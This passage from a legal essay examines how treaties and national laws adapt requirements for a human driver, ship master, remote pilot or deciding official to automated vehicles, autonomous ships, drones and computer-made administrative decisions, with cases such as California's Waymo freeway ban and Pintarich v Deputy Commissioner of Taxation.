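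The text favours the strict interpretation. Article 1 of the Vienna Convention still defines a driver as "any person who drives" a vehicle, in the version that the Dutch government website Overheid.nl lists as in force from July 2022. Someone who tells a taxi driver where to go is not driving the taxi, and it is hard to see why someone who tells software where to go would be driving either. The third interpretation is too permissive, since it would let a government escape almost any treaty rule by pointing to a technology the drafters had not imagined.

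But amending the Vienna Convention was also risky. If it had to change before driverless cars were lawful, the nearly identical wording of the Geneva Convention presumably forbade them too, and nobody could realistically amend that convention. A country that had joined both might have had to argue that the same car had a driver under one treaty but not the other. Some members suggested a separate convention instead. Others hinted that if the Forum took too long, they might leave the Vienna Convention and rejoin with a reservation.

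Article 34 bis avoids the dispute by treating the driver requirement as satisfied without stating whether the car has a driver. Countries that favoured the strict interpretation could regard this as a change in the law, and the others as confirmation of existing law. Smith considers the ambiguity deliberate and useful, because it moved the discussion from whether driverless cars were legal to what conditions would make them reasonably safe. The drawback is that the Geneva Convention's text remains as strict as it was in 1949, and countries bound only by that treaty, including the United States, still depend on a generous interpretation of it.

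Smith also raises a fourth possibility, that the company behind an automated vehicle is its driver. The company supervises the system, updates its software and maintains its data, so it both designs the vehicle and helps operate it. Neither convention adopts this idea, but some national laws have come close to it.

### The UN's newer rules

Since 2022 the UN has worked on both conditions in article 34 bis. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a separate body that deals with vehicle design, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product, record safety data and report on how their vehicles perform on the road. The system must drive at least as well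 as a competent human. The World Forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

These rules exist in two versions because they come under two agreements on vehicle standards, made in 1958 and 1998. UN News expected them to take effect within about a month, but the 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object to a new regulation. Once a country adopts the rules, they become part of the international standards that article 34 bis refers to. A manufacturer will then have to meet them before its cars can operate without a driver in that country.

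The second condition, on operation, is less advanced. A UN expert group is drafting a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic and had scheduled a session for 8 December 2025 (United Nations, *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument*, 2025). For now, each country decides who takes over the driver's remaining duties.

### Germany: a driver who may look away, then a supervisor

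Germany amended its Road Traffic Act twice, and the 2017 amendments kept the requirement for a driver. Anyone who switches on an approved automated system and uses it to control the car still counts as the driver, even while the system steers. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay if the system prompts them to or if it is obvious that they should. The car records when control passes between the driver and the system, which helps a court establish which of them was in control before a crash.

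The 2021 amendments, which took effect in July 2021, almost a year before article 34 bis, allow vehicles without a driver in operating areas that the authorities have approved. Each vehicle must have a *technical supervisor*, a natural person who can be somewhere else and look after several vehicles. The supervisor does not steer the vehicles or watch them constantly. If, for example, a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car stops and suggests a manoeuvre, which the supervisor can approve. The supervisor must also shut the system down when necessary, and contact the passengers if the car has brought itself to a safe stop.

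The vehicle's *keeper* and its manufacturer share the remaining duties. The keeper, typically the company running the service, must maintain the vehicle and ensure that someone carries out the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must show that the system can obey traffic rules and must protect it against hacking. German law had long made keepers strictly liable for most injuries their vehicles cause. The legislature kept that rule and raised the cap on damages for injuries from €5 million to €10 million where an automated system was driving.

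Germany thus kept a human controller, though one with much less to do than a driver. One person can supervise several vehicles only if the vehicles rarely need help at the same time. The law leaves it to the keeper to employ enough supervisors.

### Great Britain: companies that answer for the driving

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, follows a scheme that the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart designed. Before a car may drive itself, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must accept responsibility for how the car drives. The Act calls this company the *authorised self-driving entity*. It must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations.

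Some authorised cars will need a *user-in-charge*, meaning a person inside who could take the controls but isn't using them. While the car drives itself, that person commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. If the car signals them to take over, they have a set period to do so before the immunity ends. They keep the duties unrelated to driving, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts.

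Other cars will travel without a user-in-charge, and everyone on board will be a passenger, even someone with a driving licence. These cars need a *licensed operator*, a company that oversees the journey and deals with problems such as a breakdown. The operator may be the same company as the self-driving entity.

Under the Act, a car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would have been an offence had an individual been in control. Nobody is guilty of a crime as a result, but the regulator can order the company to correct the problem, compensate people or pay a penalty, and can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Managers can face prosecution if the company withholds or falsifies safety information. Under a separate Act of 2018, the car's insurer pays injured people first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

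This is the most complete of the three national designs, because it names a company for almost every duty the driver gives up. It is also the least tested. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### The United States: fifty answers

In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, while the states license drivers and make traffic rules. Many states have decided by statute who or what counts as the operator of a driverless car, and they disagree:

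- Texas, in a 2017 law, chose the owner of the automated driving system for the purposes of traffic law, and treated the system itself as licensed.
- Florida, in 2019, chose the system.
- California defines the operator as whoever sits in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage".

Under the Florida rule, the operator is software, so it is not obvious who should pay the fine. Florida also ordinarily requires a driver to stay after a crash and help anyone injured, even if the driver has called the police. This duty does not apply to a fully autonomous vehicle if someone promptly reports the crash on the owner's behalf, or if the car can alert the police by itself.

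California's definition is clear for a privately owned car but less so for a taxi. A Waymo passenger taps a button to begin the ride, so a lawyer might argue that the passenger engaged the technology. A court would more likely find that Waymo did, since the software was already driving when the car arrived to pick them up.

The table compares who holds each duty in the German and British designs and in California.

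| Duty | Germany, 2017 law | Germany, 2021 law | Great Britain, with user-in-charge | Great Britain, without one | California, driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | System, until the driver takes over | System | System, until the user takes over | System | System |
| Watching the road | System; the driver must stay ready | System; the supervisor responds to alerts | System; the user must respond to requests | System; the operator looks out for problems | System; the company monitors each car's status |
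| Obeying traffic rules | System, under a driver who must step in if it obviously fails | System, which the manufacturer must show can comply | Self-driving entity | Self-driving entity | Company that holds the permit |
| Looking after passengers | Driver | Supervisor, from a distance | User-in-charge | Licensed operator | Company's remote staff |
| Helping after a crash | Driver | Supervisor, from a distance | User-in-charge | Licensed operator, from a distance | Company's remote staff, through the emergency services |
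| Paying for a traffic offence | Driver, for their own lapses | Keeper, supervisor or manufacturer, each for their own duties | Self-driving entity; the user for their own lapses | Self-driving entity or operator | Company for parking; unsettled for moving offences |

In every column without a person in the car, help after a crash comes from someone who is not at the scene. A driver would have been there, but none of these laws requires a company to send a person within a few minutes, so the victim has to rely on passers-by and the emergency services for help in person.

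### An offence with nobody to ticket

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn near a drink-driving checkpoint. They stopped the car but could not write a ticket, because nobody was driving it. They reported the mistake to the company instead.

Parking is easier, because a parking ticket goes to the vehicle's registered owner, whoever parked it. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports from city figures that San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, totalling $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo received nearly as many in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Its fleet was growing, but the fines evidently didn't persuade it to stop parking illegally, and a large company can treat such sums as a business expense.

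Under AB 1777, a 2024 California statute reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the licence plate. The company must pass it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. The company may dispute what happened, and the notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe. Police can use these notices only once the DMV has made regulations for them. California chose this method instead of extending owner liability to moving offences, as some places do with speed cameras.

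The statute attaches no fine to the notices, although news reports have often called them citations, as *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) does. According to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, critics have pointed out that the statute also doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one. Phil Ting, who wrote the bill, said the DMV could use the notices, once it had enough of them, to track the safety of each fleet and adjust its permit.

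This approach makes sense because a fine is meant to make one driver more careful, whereas a thousand cars running the same software will probably repeat the same mistake until an engineer corrects it. A regulator that can see the pattern and restrict the company's permit has more influence over the software than a patrol officer writing tickets. But the evidence reaches the DMV through the company it concerns, so it would be safer for police to send each notice directly to the DMV, with a copy to the company.

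AB 1777 assigns some of the driver's other duties more firmly. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know where the cars are and be able to immobilise one or get it moved. If officials tell a company to keep its cars away from a fire, it must pass that instruction to its fleet within two minutes. Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the state added a penalty in October 2026 for companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. It had not set a fine for companies whose cars run red lights.

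### California takes Waymo off the freeway

A month later the DMV used the stronger power. Waymo had begun offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company stopped its freeway service. It recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June and began returning to freeways in July, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

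The correction did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 10 November, another tried to get around highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the vehicles behind them. A human driver would normally understand at once what the officers wanted, but a car that had learned to pass slow vehicles might treat the patrol cars as just more slow vehicles.

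The next day the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Its spokesperson told KQED that the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The ban covers Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, and will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

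The order works like the suspension of a driving licence, but on a much larger scale. If three human drivers had followed one another into the closed lanes, each might have received a ticket, and the state would have had no reason to act against anyone else. Here, one decision took a whole fleet off the freeways six days after the Burlingame incident. The DMV could act without a human driver because it could restrict Waymo's permit, and it did not need to prove that an engineer had been careless or that anyone at Waymo knew what the cars would do.

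Such a power also prevents journeys that would have been safe. Whether using it is worthwhile depends partly on how safe Waymo's cars are compared with the human drivers who replace them. Waymo's published safety analyses have found that its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers would have had.

But these are Waymo's own estimates, and they depend on how the company worked out what human drivers would have done on the same roads. They are also a poor guide to deaths, which are so rare per mile that a low count could be luck unless the fleet has driven an enormous distance.

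The analyses are even less informative about freeways. Waymo had offered public freeway rides for only about six months when it paused them in May 2026, so most of its driverless miles presumably came from city streets. A car that drives through a closed construction zone without hitting anyone doesn't appear in a count of injury crashes, even if it nearly hit workers. The DMV could therefore accept all of Waymo's findings and still have good grounds for its order.

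Waymo may continue testing on California's freeways if it puts a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). This condition restores the person the conventions originally required, but a specialist who isn't watching the road protects nobody, as the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed.

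## Command of ships and aircraft

Command means final authority over a vessel or aircraft, its crew and its emergencies, and one named person holds it at a time. A ship's master can sleep for hours and remain in command, whereas a driver who falls asleep at the wheel has stopped doing the job. While the master sleeps, a helmsman steers and an officer keeps watch, waking the master if something goes wrong. On long flights, captains rest in the same way while other pilots fly.

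Under the Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, a ship's owner may not stop the master from making any decision the master considers necessary to protect life at sea. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft and allow the pilot to break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires.

Whoever commands a ship or aircraft is also legally accountable for how they do so. The cruise ship *Costa Concordia* struck rocks off Italy in 2012, and 32 people died. Italian courts sentenced its captain, Francesco Schettino, to 16 years in prison, partly for abandoning the ship while passengers were still aboard.

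Command combines a qualification, the power to take control and the duty to answer for what happened. An AI agent that navigated better than any officer would have the power to take control, but not the qualification or the duty to answer.

### What a master has to do

Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each country to ensure that every ship flying its flag is in the charge of a qualified master and officers. It doesn't expressly require the master to be aboard, though its drafters in the 1970s had little reason to consider ships commanded from elsewhere. The crew must also be appropriate in number, but a government could argue that the appropriate number for an uncrewed ship is zero.

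The international collision regulations of 1972 are harder to reconcile with an empty bridge. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing" as well as by all other available means. If an operator ashore monitors the ship's cameras and microphones, a human is still seeing and hearing.

If software alone analyses the feeds, compliance is more doubtful. The rule lists sight and hearing separately from other means such as radar, which suggests that its drafters wanted human senses used as well as instruments. A shipowner could argue in response that the rule puts the duty on the vessel rather than on a person, and that its purpose is a full appraisal of the situation, which sensors may provide better than a tired officer.

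Under SOLAS, a master who learns that someone is in distress at sea, and who is able to help, must also go to them at full speed or record in the log why not. An uncrewed ship can relay messages, shelter a lifeboat from the wind and perhaps lower a raft, but it has nobody aboard to pull an unconscious swimmer out of the water. Its master would probably not break the law by leaving the swimmer there, because the duty covers only what the master can reasonably do. But each time an uncrewed ship replaces a crewed one, there are fewer people at sea who can help.

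### The review of the shipping treaties

In 2018 three committees of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began checking their treaties for obstacles to autonomous ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The Maritime Safety Committee, which had the largest share of the work, distinguished four degrees of autonomy.

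| Degree | Who or what controls the ship | Seafarers aboard |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers, with some automated processes | Yes, ready to take control |
| Two | People at another location | Yes, available to take control |
| Three | People at another location | No |
| Four | The ship's own operating system | Not specified |

The reviewers then took each treaty rule and asked how it would affect a ship of each degree. They sorted the rules into four groups:

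- rules that apply to autonomous ships and prevent them from operating
- rules that apply and need no change
- rules that apply and don't prevent operation, but leave gaps or need amending or clarifying
- rules that don't apply

The same rule could fall into different groups at different degrees of autonomy. For example, SOLAS requires a qualified helmsman to be available without delay when a ship uses automatic steering in heavy traffic. This requirement is easy to meet at degree one but awkward at degree three. The reviewers then considered whether a new interpretation, an amendment or a new instrument would best solve each problem.

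The first step of the review had covered 23 instruments by September 2019, according to *Report of IMO meeting September 2019* (2019) by the ITF, an international federation of transport workers' unions. The reviewers kept meeting the same problems, including what "master" and "seafarer" mean and what status a remote operator has. They also had trouble with the definition of degree four. The Maritime Safety Committee finished its review in 2021. A later paper, IMO (2022), lists three high-priority gaps: the meaning of master, crew or responsible person; the remote control station; and whether a remote operator counts as a seafarer.

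The last of these affects who needs a licence. The international convention on seafarers' training, known as STCW, covers people serving aboard ships. According to MarineLink, the negotiators' earlier common position was that STCW did not apply to masters and operators ashore, so the new rules would have to set standards for them.

Because these questions arose in so many treaties, amending each one separately could have produced several different definitions of a master. The Committee decided to write a single code instead.

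### The 2026 code

The Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships in May 2026, and the code took effect on 1 July. It is voluntary and covers cargo ships under SOLAS, generally those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the full text.

The Code defines an "agent" as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions, but the master has to be human however the ship operates. Its main provisions on command are:

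- The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times and should have the means to intervene.
- The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore, but should be aboard if anyone else is.
- Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible for the ship at any moment.
- A master taking over remotely needs enough time to understand the ship's situation first.
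- Navigation software may not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval.
- Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to the STCW standard, plus training in remote work.

The second provision partly addresses the concerns of working captains. In *MASS*, an article for the Nautical Institute, Elsayed treats the master's location as a critical safety question and argues for adequate crewing as a precaution, even during trials.

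The Code keeps the master's duty to rescue people and calls for equipment that people in the water can use without a crew's help. Anyone who gets aboard should have safe accommodation and a way to talk to the operations centre. A remote operator may keep the look-out from ashore, but the ship must still comply with the collision regulations. The wording of those regulations is unchanged, so whether software alone can keep the look-out is still an open question.

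IMO plans to collect evidence from ships that use the Code, then adopt a mandatory version in 2030 through a new chapter of SOLAS, to take effect on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's account of the May meeting, several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and proposed 2036. The Committee had no time to design the evidence-gathering phase, so it put this on the agenda for December 2026. Until the mandatory version takes effect, each government decides whether to apply the Code to its ships. One delegation reiterated its country's right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

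### Pilotless aircraft and the remote pilot

Article 8 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, aviation's founding treaty, prohibits flying a pilotless aircraft over a member country without that country's special authorisation. It also obliges members to control such flights so that they don't endanger other civil aircraft. Pilotless aircraft were already familiar when the delegates met, because German V-1 flying bombs had been hitting London for months. The road conventions required a driver, but article 8 allows flight without a pilot if every country on the route gives permission.

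The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards under the Convention, treats an aircraft as pilotless under article 8 if no pilot is aboard, even if someone on the ground is flying it. But its standards for such aircraft still require a pilot. In 2012 it defined a *remote pilot* as someone to whom the operator gives duties essential to the flight and who handles the controls as needed. Its licence for remote pilots has applied since November 2022. The standards do not cover aircraft that allow no human intervention in flight.

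The US rules for small drones, Part 107, have used a similar model since 2016. A certified remote pilot in command is the final authority on each flight, must normally keep the drone in sight, and may fly only one at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. These limits make parcel delivery by drone expensive because each drone needs its own pilot nearby.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) and flying at or below 400 feet. The drones would largely fly themselves, with staff giving them simple commands instead of steering by hand. The company would appoint an *operations supervisor*, responsible for all its flights, and *flight coordinators*, who would oversee particular flights and step in when necessary. One coordinator could oversee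 several drones. Neither role would require an FAA pilot certificate, so the company would have to ensure its staff were competent.

President Trump ordered the FAA to finish the rule by early February 2026, but in late January the agency reopened public comments on how drones and other aircraft should avoid each other. The proposal is not binding, and a final rule can change any of these details.

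Part 108 as proposed would divide the captain's job. The supervisor has authority over every flight but may not be watching any of them. The coordinator watches the flights, much like Germany's technical supervisor for cars, but holds no captain's licence that could be revoked. The company is responsible for the result. This arrangement is sensible for a drone carrying a parcel, since it has no crew to command or passengers to evacuate, and the right response to most emergencies is to land. It is less convincing for drones near the weight limit, because landing one in the wrong place could kill several people.

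### Ten ships and two emergencies

Suppose Ingrid is the qualified master of ten uncrewed cargo ships and works nights in an operations centre in Norway. At 3.12 a.m. she receives an alert of an engine-room fire on one of the ships, off Portugal. A minute later, another loses its steering in the Dover Strait, with a ferry approaching.

The Code covers part of this. Ingrid's screen should group alerts by ship and let her send one ship's alerts to a colleague's workstation. Each ship should also have a *fallback state*, a safe condition it enters when it can no longer operate normally, such as stopping or anchoring. That might give her a few minutes, although a ship that stops in a busy strait is a hazard.

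When an emergency occurs, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control until it ends. Ingrid is the master of both ships and can't be dedicated to both. She could hand one to another master, but the Code requires that the new master first have enough time to understand the situation, and Ingrid remains responsible until then. Sending a colleague the alerts doesn't transfer command. The Committee considered separate provisions on delegating a master's tasks and decided none were needed at this stage.

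How often this would happen depends on how much attention each ship needs. If each of the ten needs Ingrid's full attention 2% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 1.6% of the time, or roughly 142 hours a year. Real problems would also cluster, because a storm, a satellite failure or a faulty software update could affect several ships together. People are poor at watching systems that seldom fail, so she might be slow to notice the first problem.

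The negotiators have never settled whether one person may command ten ships at once. In 2023 a joint working group of the three committees agreed that a master could be responsible for several ships at once "under certain conditions", according to IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session*. It left the committees to decide the conditions. The Maritime Safety Committee endorsed this approach later that year.

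Two years later nobody had worked out the conditions. The Council of the EU's *Development of a Goal-Based Instrument for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2025) contains a draft submission led by Germany that lists the UK, the Netherlands, Spain and international bodies representing shipmasters and transport workers as co-sponsors. The sponsors pointed out that the negotiators had not discussed the idea in detail and that it was critical to defining the master's role. They wanted the voluntary code to keep existing crewing principles and to leave the question for the evidence-gathering phase.

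The final Code limits each ship to one master at a time but neither allows nor forbids one master commanding several ships at once. Article 94 has the same gap, since the same person can be the master in charge of each of ten ships. The decision therefore falls to the flag state that approves each ship. The Code suggests that a flag state may need to review its approval when a centre approved for one ship adds a second.

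Supporters of multiple commands can point out that a master stays in command while asleep. If command doesn't require constant attention, a master could hold several commands as long as competent people are watching each ship and can get the master's help in time. On most nights, Ingrid's ten ships might need less of her attention than one old freighter with a bad engine would.

But a conventional master who wakes to an emergency has only one ship to save. The law lets masters defy their employers because it expects them to put that ship and the lives around it first. Ingrid, who doesn't share the danger, has to decide which of her ships gets help, a decision normally made by a fleet manager. She may well be the master of all ten ships on a quiet night, but when she has to choose between them at 3.13 a.m., one of them has a master in name only.

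A limit on the number of ships per master would reduce this risk but not remove it, because two ships are enough to cause the problem. Flag states could instead require a centre to have enough qualified masters on duty, already familiar with the ships, to take over every ship that could plausibly fail at the same time. They could test this with unannounced drills that measure how long it takes to give the second ship its own master.

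## Deeming and other ways to amend a human requirement

Article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention left the driver requirement in place but required governments to treat it as satisfied. This is a *deeming provision*, a clause that requires courts to treat one thing as if it were another, usually with the words "is deemed to be" or "is taken to be". Lawyers call the result a legal fiction because everyone involved knows the statement may be untrue.

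Legal fictions are much older than computers. A Roman citizen captured by an enemy became a slave, and slaves could not leave a valid will. Roman law therefore treated a citizen who died in captivity as having died at the moment of capture, which kept his will valid. In Germany today, some permits count as granted if the authority misses its deadline, although nobody has decided anything. The federal government's progress report, *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), describes plans to make this the rule instead of the exception, with a bill due before the cabinet by the end of 2026.

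Courts apply a legal fiction only as far as its purpose requires. In *Fowler v HMRC* (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered a tax statute that treats employed divers in UK waters as self-employed. Mr Fowler, a diver who lived in South Africa, argued that he therefore also counted as self-employed under the tax treaty between the two countries, which would have freed him from UK tax. The court disagreed, because Parliament had created the fiction to adjust how divers are taxed, and the fiction did not affect which country could tax them.

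A deeming provision can settle whose decision a software output counts as, or whether a formal requirement is met, but it can't make the decision correct or give anyone the means to notice a mistake.

### Six techniques

Lawmakers and courts have at least five alternatives to deeming. The full set is:

- deeming the human requirement to be met
- reading the old words broadly enough to cover the machine
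- barring the objection that no human took part, as article 5 of the UNCITRAL Model Law does for contracts
- creating a new human role, such as Germany's technical supervisor for driverless cars or FINRA's registered algorithm developer
- moving the duty to a company, as Great Britain has done with its authorised self-driving entities
- rewriting the rule around the result it was meant to achieve

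Official decisions, such as visas, tax assessments and welfare payments, are a hard test for all six approaches because statutes usually give the power to decide to a particular officeholder, and people expect a human to consider their case.

### Australia: the minister who is taken to have decided

Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act, introduced in 2001, lets the Minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the Minister's own (LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales). If the law states that "the Minister may grant a visa" and a computer grants one under this section, the Minister has legally granted it. The programs must operate "under the Minister's control". In 2012, the immigration department cited this section when a senator asked what authority it had for relying on its SkillSelect program (Parliament of Australia, *Question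 Taken on Notice*, 2012).

Social security law gained a similar provision, section 6A, in the same year. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) reports 46 instances of federal Acts that authorised automated decisions by November 2024. Most systems in use were fairly simple programs that applied fixed rules, for instance to calculate a payment.

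Section 101B of the National Health Act, reproduced in AustLII's *National Health Act 1953*, shows how a fuller version works:

1. The minister, the head of the department or the head of Medicare arranges for a program to take administrative action.
2. Whatever the program does under that arrangement counts as that person's own act.
3. The same person may replace the program's decision if satisfied that it is incorrect.

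The third step is a power, not a duty, so nobody has to look for errors. It also lets the government withdraw a mistaken decision that favoured the citizen.

OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts Australia's federal bills, advises that a computer needs express statutory authority to make a decision under an Act. It says the clause giving that authority should also nominate, by title, a natural person who is ultimately responsible. But the note accepts that an agency with its own legal personality can be the nominee, so the responsible "person" may not be a human being.

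This fiction benefits the public because someone who receives a refusal from a computer can challenge it as an officeholder's decision.

### Pintarich: a letter without a decision

Joseph Pintarich's dispute with the Australian tax office, which he lost, shows what can happen without such a clause. Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late and owed A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer spoke to both men, typed some details into a system that generated letters from templates, and sent the resulting letter without reading it.

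The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43, described as including interest, by 30 January 2015. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him he still owed most of the interest. The officer testified that he had agreed only to a payment date for the tax itself, and that he had never considered cancelling the interest because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority.

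In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the natural meaning of the tax office's letter to Pintarich was that the payment would clear his whole debt. He still lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had gone through the mental process, so no decision bound the tax office. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and expected such cases to be rare.

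Justice Kerr, dissenting, doubted that such cases would be rare. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. He compared the case to an official who dictates a letter, gets back a mistyped version and signs it unread. He warned that agencies could otherwise disown their letters by pointing to what their staff had privately thought. In his view, the legal concept of a decision "cannot be static", because machines now make decisions without human mental input.

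The High Court declined to hear a further appeal, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*. The majority acknowledged that its definition might not suit every legal question, which narrows the ruling. By contrast, the objective theory in contract law would probably have bound a company that sent the same letter, whatever its employee had been thinking.

Suppose the tax office had used an AI agent that read the accountant's request, weighed the reasons and cancelled the interest. Although the agent would have considered the request far more carefully than the officer did, there would still be no decision under the majority's test, because no human reached a conclusion. There probably would be one under Justice Kerr's test, and there would be one under a deeming provision. But if that provision came with a power of substitution like the one in the National Health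 Act, the office could perhaps have replaced the decision, and Pintarich might still have lost.

### Germany: only where there is no choice to make

German lawyers had the same argument decades earlier. Critics in the 1950s argued that an official act requires an exercise of human will. Others replied that officials exercise their will when they decide to hand a procedure over to a machine. In *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, Ludwigs and Velling (2023) find this reply convincing. It relies on a broad reading of the old words and resembles the Singapore court's search for intent in the programming of B2C2's software.

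Parliament settled the matter with section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017. Under the text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a fully automated official act only if a legal rule permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do, such as whether to order the demolition of an illegal garage. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether the facts meet a standard, such as whether a candidate's work is good enough.

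Section 35a allows an act to be issued without an official. It does not treat an official as having acted, so it is closer to barring an objection than to deeming. The second condition limits the section to cases where the law allows only one correct answer. The parliamentary committee that proposed the section reasoned that discretion and individual assessment both require human will.

Online car registration is one of the main uses. Another is issuing notices that demand the household broadcasting fee, which broadcasters may do automatically on the same terms, provided the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment (Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*). Under a companion rule, if a citizen reports something relevant that the program would not pick up, the authority must take it into account, and an official may have to take over the case.

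Section 35a is a general rule, and Ludwigs and Velling explain that a more specific statute can override it, subject to the constitution. They describe the section's condition as a warning to later legislatures. German tax law already uses a looser test, which allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Taxpayers can have an official handle their case by filling in a field on the return.

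Some German scholars consider section 35a a brake on digital government. Its main advantage is that it requires considering what kind of judgement a task involves before automating it. In Australia, OPC now similarly advises departments to consult the Attorney-General's Department before they automate discretionary decisions, but this advice is not law. Austria may follow Germany. Its government introduced a bill in 2026 (Bundeskanzleramt's *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026)), and the draft published by Parlament Österreich would allow fully automated written decisions even in administrative penalty proceedings.

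### An author who wrote nothing

The UK used deeming for computer output long before generative AI. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works that a computer generates without a human author. The author "shall be taken to be" the person who made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation.

It can be unclear who made the arrangements. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court held that a video game's designer, not the player, had made the arrangements for creating the images that appeared on screen during play. The user who prompts an AI image generator has a better claim than that player did, but the company that built the model has a claim too.

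Section 9(3) treats the person who made the arrangements for a work as its author, but that may not be enough for copyright, because a picture or a story must also be original. English courts now ask whether the work reflects the author's own free and creative choices, and someone who merely made the arrangements may have made none. The section's future has been in doubt since December 2024, when the government consulted on repealing it and questioned whether many people used the protection.

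### Rewriting the driver's seat

US vehicle safety standards made many assumptions about drivers, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first tried to deal with them by interpretation. Google, which was developing a car without a steering wheel or pedals, asked NHTSA how the standards would apply. In February 2016 NHTSA replied that it would interpret "driver" in this context to mean the self-driving system.

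Reading "driver" generously enough to include software worked for some provisions, but not for a standard that required the brakes to be controlled by foot. NHTSA told Google that it would need an exemption or a change to the rules.

In March 2022 NHTSA rewrote its crash protection standards for cars without manual controls. It worked out what each reference to the driver's seat was meant to protect, then applied that protection to whoever might now sit there. The old standards assumed an adult behind the wheel, but in a car with no steering wheel a child could sit in the front left seat, a danger that deeming would have hidden. The new rules therefore extend the requirements that protect children from airbags to that seat. Vehicles that carry only goods are exempt from the occupant protection requirements because they have no occupants.

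Rewriting produces better rules, but slowly. NHTSA answered Google within a few months, while the 2022 rule took another six years and dealt only with crash protection. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to revise its standards on gear selection, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lights.

### Functional equivalence and non-discrimination

Drafters of commercial law have names for two of these approaches. *Functional equivalence* means identifying a requirement's purpose and specifying another way to achieve it. UNCITRAL applied it to electronic signatures in its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce. A handwritten signature identifies the signer and shows that they approve the document, so under the Model Law an electronic method that does both reliably enough can satisfy a signature requirement. NHTSA took the same approach when it rewrote its rules on the driver's seat.

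*Non-discrimination* is more modest. It only stops courts from refusing to recognise something merely because it is electronic or automated.

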